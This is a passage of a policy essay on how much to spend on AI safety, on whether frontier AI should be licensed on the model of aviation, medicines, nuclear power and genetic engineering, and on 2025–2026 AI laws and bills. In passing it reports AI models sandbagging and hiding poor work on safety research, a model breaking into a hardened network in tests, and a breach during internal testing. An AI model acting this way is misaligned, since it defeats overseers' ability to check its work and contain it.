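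s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the product of the three is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

The full model gives much larger numbers. Its main case assumes a 1% risk over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Klement's investor blog post, *Preventing the terminator scenario*, reports that the paper's figure is 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if future generations count as well.

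With Jones's other numbers unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero if spending a full year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk, or if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. In the 2023 debate on AI risk, the median skeptic's estimate was below the 0.24% threshold, and the median worried participant's was far above it.

The effectiveness of safety research is even less certain than the risk. When Jones tested the model with randomly chosen values, the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0 to 99%. Optimal spending still averaged above 8% of GDP, but that average reflects the ranges Jones chose, not measurements of what safety research achieves. The paper is a good argument for funding such research and finding out how well it works.

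### Waiting to learn about harms

Society may also learn how dangerous AI is before coming to depend on it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector decides when to switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back.

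In the paper's example, people initially believe there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, so the safest sectors should switch first and the most dangerous last.

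Adoption should be very slow in this example, taking about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because its potential for harm grows along with its abilities, and because faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little.

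Several assumptions produce this result, and changing them can reverse it:

- The damage after a disaster exceeds what the technology produces. If it is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.
- Nothing prevents misuse. If regulation could, faster adoption might be best.
- People learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces it with the assumption that people discover harm only by using AI, and are more likely to notice it the more they use it.

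Suppose the harm from AI, if real, would be four times the benefit. If society cannot learn whether the harm is real, it should use AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose there are two equally important periods, and full use in the first reveals any harm in time for society to stop before the second. Using AI is then worthwhile up to a probability of 40%, because the value of what society learns can outweigh an expected loss in the first period.

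The advantage of using AI early to learn about its harms shrinks if society can't stop using it later. In that case, optimists should hold back somewhat in the first period, while pessimists may still want to try AI on a small scale to learn more. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, society doesn't need to use AI more widely just to learn about it.

Both kinds of learning happen in practice, as in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests and the failures that OpenAI's staff noticed only during long use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) prefers small experiments to a pause and wants them to identify harms while the damage can still be limited.

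That is good advice for the harms Gans mostly has in mind, such as misinformation, disrupted schooling or job loss. It doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use the knowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't fit extinction well either, because it measures harm as lost output, which they note may be wrong for existential risk.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model is more useful for deciding where to allow AI. Companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. This supports restricting AI in, say, power grids more directly than it supports requiring a license to train a frontier model.

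### Bostrom and the deaths during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest recent case against long delays. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it now, instead of never, would then increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

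The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting allows safety research to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. The best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for different speeds of safety progress, include:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
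| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

These percentages are proportional, so a fall of 10% takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. At that speed, the launch in the model always happens once the risk is down to about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, which is roughly the chance that a person would miss the benefits of a successful launch by waiting.

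That calculation depends on a questionable assumption about mortality. The model gives people 40 more years on average by assuming that 2.5% of them die every year, starting now. The actual rate is about 0.8% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die later. Using the actual rate increases the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to roughly a decade. Bostrom's approach can therefore support a substantial delay even if only people alive today count.

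The results also change with other assumptions. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. Waiting also becomes more attractive if simpler AI or ordinary medicine can slow aging first.

In later versions of the model, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. The best plan is then often to develop superintelligence quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. This conflicts with Lifland's call for a pause as soon as possible, and the disagreement is partly about when safety research is most productive. Bostrom assumes this speedup without data to support it. The plan also requires that a finished system be safe to study before release, but OpenAI's July breach happened during internal testing.

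Bostrom also adds safety tests, which allow an early launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it fails. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. This supports mandatory testing if governments and companies act on the results. The simulated tests were crude, but the model also left out systems that deliberately do badly on tests, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research.

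In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. A reader quoted in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people care about more than their own remaining years, and also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and said that concern for children favors a later launch while concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. He also defended leaving out future generations, telling another critic that governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

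That fairly describes how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they are right. A parent willing to undergo risky surgery might still refuse a treatment that could also kill all their descendants. Bostrom presents the paper as one perspective among several and says that no policy follows from it alone.

### What licensing would have to achieve

Under Jones's rule, licensing can make AI worth using if it reduces risk by a larger proportion than it reduces growth. Suppose that unregulated AI would bring 10% growth and a 2% annual risk of catastrophe. The ratio of growth to risk is 5, so society should not use it. If licensing lowered growth to 8% but halved the risk, the ratio would be 8, and AI would be worth using for a time. If licensing lowered growth to 8% and left the risk unchanged, the ratio would be 4 and everyone would be worse off.

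These models also assume that one decision-maker controls AI for everyone, which no single country does. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push research into the military. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly afterward. Allowing a launch once a system meets a safety standard might be better in theory, but Bostrom doubts that officials could define the standard precisely enough.

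In Jones's models, everyone also gets the same growth in consumption. Jones notes that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. That holds only if they receive some of the extra consumption. A worker who loses a job to AI and gets no share of the gains bears the same risk of extinction as everyone else for no benefit. By Jones's rule, that worker should want AI stopped at once. A guaranteed income would give such a worker some reason to accept the risk.

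## Licensing in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and genetic engineering

Economic models can't show how much licensing improves safety, so people who want it for AI point to industries that already require it. Amodei compares today's frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, but thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material that could be used in a weapon. Critics cite some of the same industries as warnings. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear plants in the late 1970s, for example, and new medicines take years to reach patients.

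These industries share a method called approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) defines it as a scheme in which a company can't sell, or sometimes even develop, a product until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The burden of proof is on the company rather than the regulator.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses airplanes in stages. A manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design, a production certificate to build copies, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. To earn a type certificate, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA on tests for each safety requirement, then runs them on prototypes on the ground and in flight. A failure that would probably destroy the plane must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

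The US government began certifying aircraft under a 1926 law. The aviation industry supported the law because it doubted that many people would fly without federal safety standards. The FAA was created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the agency's creation as an example of governments acting only after a catastrophe. The agency did follow a catastrophe, but the government had already been certifying aircraft for about 30 years.

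Flying has since become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide chance of dying per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

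Barnett credits better technology, extensive training and regulators for making flying safer, but the study didn't measure how much each contributed. Passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die as those in the safest group, although airlines everywhere fly many of the same certified aircraft. Much of that gap probably comes from training, maintenance, airports and accident investigation. A one-time license to release an AI model would therefore copy only part of what made flying safe.

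The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do many of its checks. In March 2017 it certified the MAX as a new version of a 1967 design. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats this as evidence that the rules were flawed. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with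 new technology in existing aircraft models. AI developers revise their models far more often than Boeing revises its planes, so a licensing authority would constantly have to decide which changes need a new review.

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new ones. In July 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Scripps News, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026).

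### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses each drug for particular uses. A company first studies toxicity and dosage in the laboratory and in animals, then runs several phases of human trials, which may involve thousands of patients. The company must show that the drug is safe and effective. FDA experts then usually take 6 to 10 months to review the results. Amodei estimates that the whole regulatory process takes seven or eight years.

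Disasters shaped this system. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after testing only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety, though Salvador notes that the law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug.

The next reform followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. There were 17 such births in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA more time to review new drugs and required companies to show in trials that their drugs worked.

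Thalidomide is probably the best example of licensing preventing a disaster, because other rich countries allowed the drug and thousands of children were born with birth defects. But the 1938 law had already kept it off the American market, so the case doesn't show that the stricter 1962 law did more good than harm.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs per year fell by more than half after the 1962 US drug law. He argued that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. It is uncertain how much of the fall the law caused, because drug research also became less productive in Britain in the 1960s, though by less than in the United States.

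A change in 1992 allows a better comparison. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later.

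These results are a good argument for giving a licensing authority enough staff. They don't show whether patients would be better off without licensing, because both studies compare faster reviews with slower ones.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the critics' favorite example. An American company needs a permit to build a reactor and a license to operate it, though since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. It has to analyze possible accidents in detail and show that the plant's safety systems could handle them. Congress introduced licensing in 1954, without a disaster to prompt it, when it ended the federal government's monopoly on nuclear technology and let private companies build reactors.

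Nuclear licensing is slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for one design, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took about six years to certify it. The NRC took four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which in 2012 became the first approved for construction since 1978. Construction then took more than a decade and cost over twice the original budget of about $14 billion.

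Vogtle's history suggests that licensing was not the main cause of delay there, but safety rules can also make construction itself more expensive. Researchers disagree about how much they have done so. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* that costs were already climbing steeply for American reactors begun around 1970, well before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Reactors unfinished at the time of the accident became even more expensive, partly because the rules changed during construction. In South Korea, which built similar designs repeatedly, costs fell.

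*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules explain only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Demand also mattered, since utilities began canceling orders in the mid-1970s, when electricity use was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Regulation clearly contributed to the collapse in construction, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

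The collapse probably led to deaths, whatever its cause. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fuels that pollute the air. A regulator that answers only for reactor accidents has little reason to count the people who die because a reactor was never built. An AI regulator would have the same bias if the law that governed it mentioned only AI's dangers.

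### Genetic engineering

In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and infect people. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger, but continued to rule out the riskiest experiments.

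The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules in 1976. Scientists with NIH funding had to use one of four levels of laboratory security, and for many experiments they also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The rules were weaker than a licensing system because private companies could legally ignore them.

Researchers then tested their fears. The weakened bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumor virus were much less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

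Berg (2008), in *Asilomar 1975: DNA Modification Secured*, wrote that scientists had since done countless recombinant DNA experiments without a reported incident. That record doesn't show whether the precautions prevented an accident or the danger was never there. But the precautions burdened research less than a permanent ban would have, and the authorities loosened them when evidence arrived, which counts against the fear that early rules always become permanent.

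Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for a temporary pause in AI development, but the scientists there had advantages that AI developers lack. Their profession was small and depended on public money, and little profit was at stake yet. They could also test the main danger in mice within a few years.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Many proposals to license AI date from 2023. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI supported licensing requirements of the kind common in high-risk industries, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the most careful of these proposals. Its authors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

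One paper describes a license to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The development license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. The paper notes that even experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and that American laboratories must register with the government before keeping certain dangerous pathogens.

Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing justified only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules could not control. They did not think the AI systems of 2023 were dangerous enough to need a license. They also warned against rushing and noted that researchers still lacked a reliable set of tests for dangerous abilities.

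Other proposals went further. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on releasing any advanced system until its developer shows that it is ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Neither the FAA nor the FDA requires anything so broad. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the 2023 AI summit in Britain, would require proof of safety before dangerous training runs and prohibit any run above 10^24 computing operations, roughly the amount used to train the original ChatGPT. That limit would have banned all of today's frontier models, which exceed it many times over.

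Salvador worked out how licensing might operate, using aircraft certification as the model:

1. Before training a model above a compute threshold, a company submits its plans, its forecast of the model's abilities and its security measures. It can't start without authorization.
2. During training, the regulator monitors progress and agrees with the company on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one.
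3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its use and keeps watching it after release.

Salvador concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for AI or design experiments that reliably show each one is met. The other industries have had the most practice at these two steps.

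### How well the comparisons fit

The four industries differ from frontier AI in ways that affect what a license could achieve:

| | Accepted safety tests | Worst plausible harm | Ease of copying | Danger before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes, with numerical limits | Hundreds of deaths per crash | Needs a factory | Mainly to test crews |
| Medicines | Yes, controlled trials | Harm to many patients | Needs a factory | Mainly to trial volunteers |
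| Nuclear plants | Yes, largely by calculation | Contamination of a region | Needs a huge plant | Little until fueling |
| Engineered organisms | Few in 1974, better by 1980 | Possibly global | Can reproduce | Yes, in the laboratory |
| Frontier AI | For some dangers only | Possibly global | Needs only the model's files and hardware | Yes, in training and internal use |

AI differs most from aircraft and medicines, the two industries that advocates cite most often, and is closest to the genetic engineering of 1974.

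The lack of accepted tests is the most serious problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI, and that existing AI standards are almost entirely about process. A company can follow a good process and still build a dangerous model, as Boeing followed the established process with the 737 MAX. Drug trials work because a disease doesn't change its behavior to defeat the test, whereas people who want to misuse AI keep looking for new ways around its safeguards.

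In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell explain why drug-style approval fits AI badly. A drug has a fixed formula, but companies keep modifying AI models and building them into other software, so it is hard to say what the regulated product is. Many companies may share responsibility for the result, and harm from one system may spread to people who never used it. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval regulation altogether, but they suggest first learning from other kinds of AI rules and improving the tests.

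A regulator has less power to correct a mistake when the product can be copied. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX, and Salvador wants an AI regulator to have a similar power to recall models. That would work for models that run only on a company's own servers, but nobody can recall a stolen model, or an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Releasing a model's weights therefore requires stronger evidence of safety than letting a new airplane fly, and security against theft has to begin before training ends.

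National licensing also protects people less from foreign AI than from foreign drugs. The FDA can keep a foreign drug out of American pharmacies, but an American license wouldn't stop someone overseas from using a foreign model to design a virus. A paper from the Hoover Institution adds that dozens of nations pursue AI and researchers publish their methods. This objection matters less for the United States, where the leading developers are, than for Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that very strict British rules could sacrifice AI's benefits without significantly reducing the global risk.

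Nuclear licensing is the best model for dangers that arise before an AI model is released, because it starts before construction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs. As the risks grow, companies might have to submit a safety case (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe) and eventually wait for approval.

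AI also changes faster than any of these technologies. Mark and Scher expect a well-designed license to survive a constitutional challenge, but see slow federal rulemaking as the largest obstacle. Changing rules too readily is also a danger, since in nuclear power a change in the middle of a project can be very expensive. An AI regulator could limit this cost by updating its tests often but applying new ones only to training runs that haven't started.

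### Regulatory capture and private evaluators

Aviation provides some support for the fear that AI companies would capture their regulator. The House report blames the MAX crashes partly on "regulatory capture" of the FAA by Boeing. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. But Senate Commerce Committee staff, working under a Republican chairman, also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

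Regulatory capture is a real danger of licensing, but it isn't inevitable. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors, and Congress split it up largely because of that conflict. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing, more than three decades passed in which nobody started building a new reactor. That is hard to explain if the industry controlled the commission. Similarly, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, though its manufacturer pressed her repeatedly.

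Licensing can also favor large companies without improper influence. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that the burden of licensing could hold back useful safety research by smaller groups. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for small developers. They also suggest guarding against regulatory capture by including many interest groups in rulemaking, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before they work for a company they regulated. They want the government to hire more AI experts, since a regulator that understands less than the companies has to rely on what they tell it. The FAA's misunderstanding of MCAS is an example of this problem.

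Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects. Private evaluators could pay higher salaries and keep up with the technology more easily. But the government also authorized Boeing's employees to do checks on its behalf, and the inspector general found that the arrangement didn't make them independent enough. Outside firms would be an improvement, though they too may be lenient with a developer that chooses and pays them.

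A field experiment in India suggests a remedy. Factories in the state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew their measurements might be rechecked. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model, but the incentives are similar. An AI law could copy the design by having the regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers.

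### The industries left out

Advocates and critics of licensing both choose their examples from industries that governments decided to license. Governments let companies sell personal computers and most software without prior approval, and few people now think that was a mistake. If governments had required approval for software in 1980, people might now credit licensing for its safety record, and nobody would know which products had never appeared.

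Accident trends have a similar weakness. Governments often tighten rules after an unusually bad disaster, so the following years would probably look better even if the new rules did nothing. Airplanes would also have become somewhat safer without the FAA, because crashes are bad for business. Thalidomide, faster drug reviews and the Gujarat trial are stronger evidence because they let researchers compare places or firms under different rules. But all three involve harms that people could observe and count, and no industry's history shows whether a license can prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

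## AI controls proposed and tried since 2025

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a license to train or release a frontier model. Since 2025 they have relied mainly on disclosure rules, general duties to manage risk and voluntary promises. In autumn 2026, American legislators and AI developers proposed much stricter measures, including a waiting period between generations of models and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

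### Rules already on the books

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, but the act doesn't let officials stop a company from training or releasing a model.

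The law defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the test for deception.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027, so it has no results yet. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey groups these laws with a newer one in Illinois and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

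Early signs on compliance are mixed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy for its actual decisions. A company may have good reasons to do this, but a regulator then learns less from the public document about how the company behaves. METR had to read the private version of the report to show that Anthropic's August statement about its research speed was misleading.

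Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, summarize their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

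A few months of enforcement is too little to show whether these powers prevent accidents. They also apply mainly to models offered in Europe. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind the July breach, so the powers probably would not have covered it. A July 2026 amendment postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

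### The June withdrawal and the September accord

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, forcing the company to withdraw them until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October Lawfare analysis, describes the result as licensing in practice.

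The withdrawal shows that the US government can quickly take an American company's model off the market without a new law, but it is poor evidence that doing so improves safety. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 19-day withdrawal removed a danger or how another company could avoid the same treatment, whereas a licensing law would at least have to state its criteria.

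On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that the companies have until December 31 to do so, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

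| Measure | Companies affected | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers above 10^26 operations | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | European Commission, after release |
| US export controls | Developers whose models the Commerce Department restricts | Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Nobody |

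### Federal bills short of a ban

Several bills in Congress would require testing or increase federal oversight. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test every model above a compute threshold before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would also have to plan for superintelligence, and the bill's text on congress.wiki lists nationalization among the options to study.

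Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill in June 2026. It would override some state AI laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Obernolte followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

Two other proposals respond to harm to individuals and businesses. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Representative Pramila Jayapal opens her case for a charter requirement with a 19-year-old who died after following ChatGPT's advice on drugs. That death is an argument for safer consumer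 products, which a government could require without controlling how companies train frontier models.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the release. A release could be halted only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and only if the model could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage.

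Requiring a judge's approval protects companies against arbitrary or political decisions, a real concern after June. But a court would want proof that a catastrophe is close, and current tests rarely provide it. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from stopping a release. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause that would override state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

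Londoño at the Cato Institute would rather have Congress pass light-touch rules. Experience so far partly supports this view, since disclosure has cost little and has already let outsiders catch a misleading claim, but it doesn't show that disclosure is enough. A company could honestly report that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, and nobody could stop it under California's law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

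The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, S. 5493, combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system. Its main provisions are:

- **Superintelligence.** The bill bans building or deploying a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- **Precursor traits.** It also bans any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and modifying its own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally.
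- **Pause.** Work on models trained with 10^25 or more operations stops at once. It can resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
- **Licensing.** Companies that build or sell advanced AI then need a charter from the department. They must submit plans before development and get approval before public release.
- **Penalties.** People face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face forced dissolution.
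- **Foreign policy.** The United States must seek international agreements against superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to prevent it elsewhere.

Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) takes the threshold and the conditions for ending the pause from the sponsors' summary. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covers the approval process.

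The bill's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains. This narrows the ban on superintelligence, but the list of precursor traits makes the bill as a whole very broad again.

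Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw systems companies already use. The sponsors' press release supports this reading, because it describes current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which are precursor traits. In tests that also support it, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network and GPT-6 Astra concealed its poor work on safety research. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

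Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he wants medical breakthroughs from the technology. The pause exempts smaller models, but the ban on precursor traits would still cover them because it has no compute threshold in the passages Schlangen quotes. Legislators could fix much of this by banning specific levels of ability, such as doing AI research without human help, but they would need tests that measure those levels reliably.

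The pause has the opposite weakness. Its threshold is precise but can miss capable models. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Many companies can afford that. The DeepSeek base model that made California's 2024 bill look outdated needed only about 3 × 10^24 operations, judging by its published size and training data, so it would have been exempt. As training methods improve, a growing number of dangerous models will fall below any fixed threshold.

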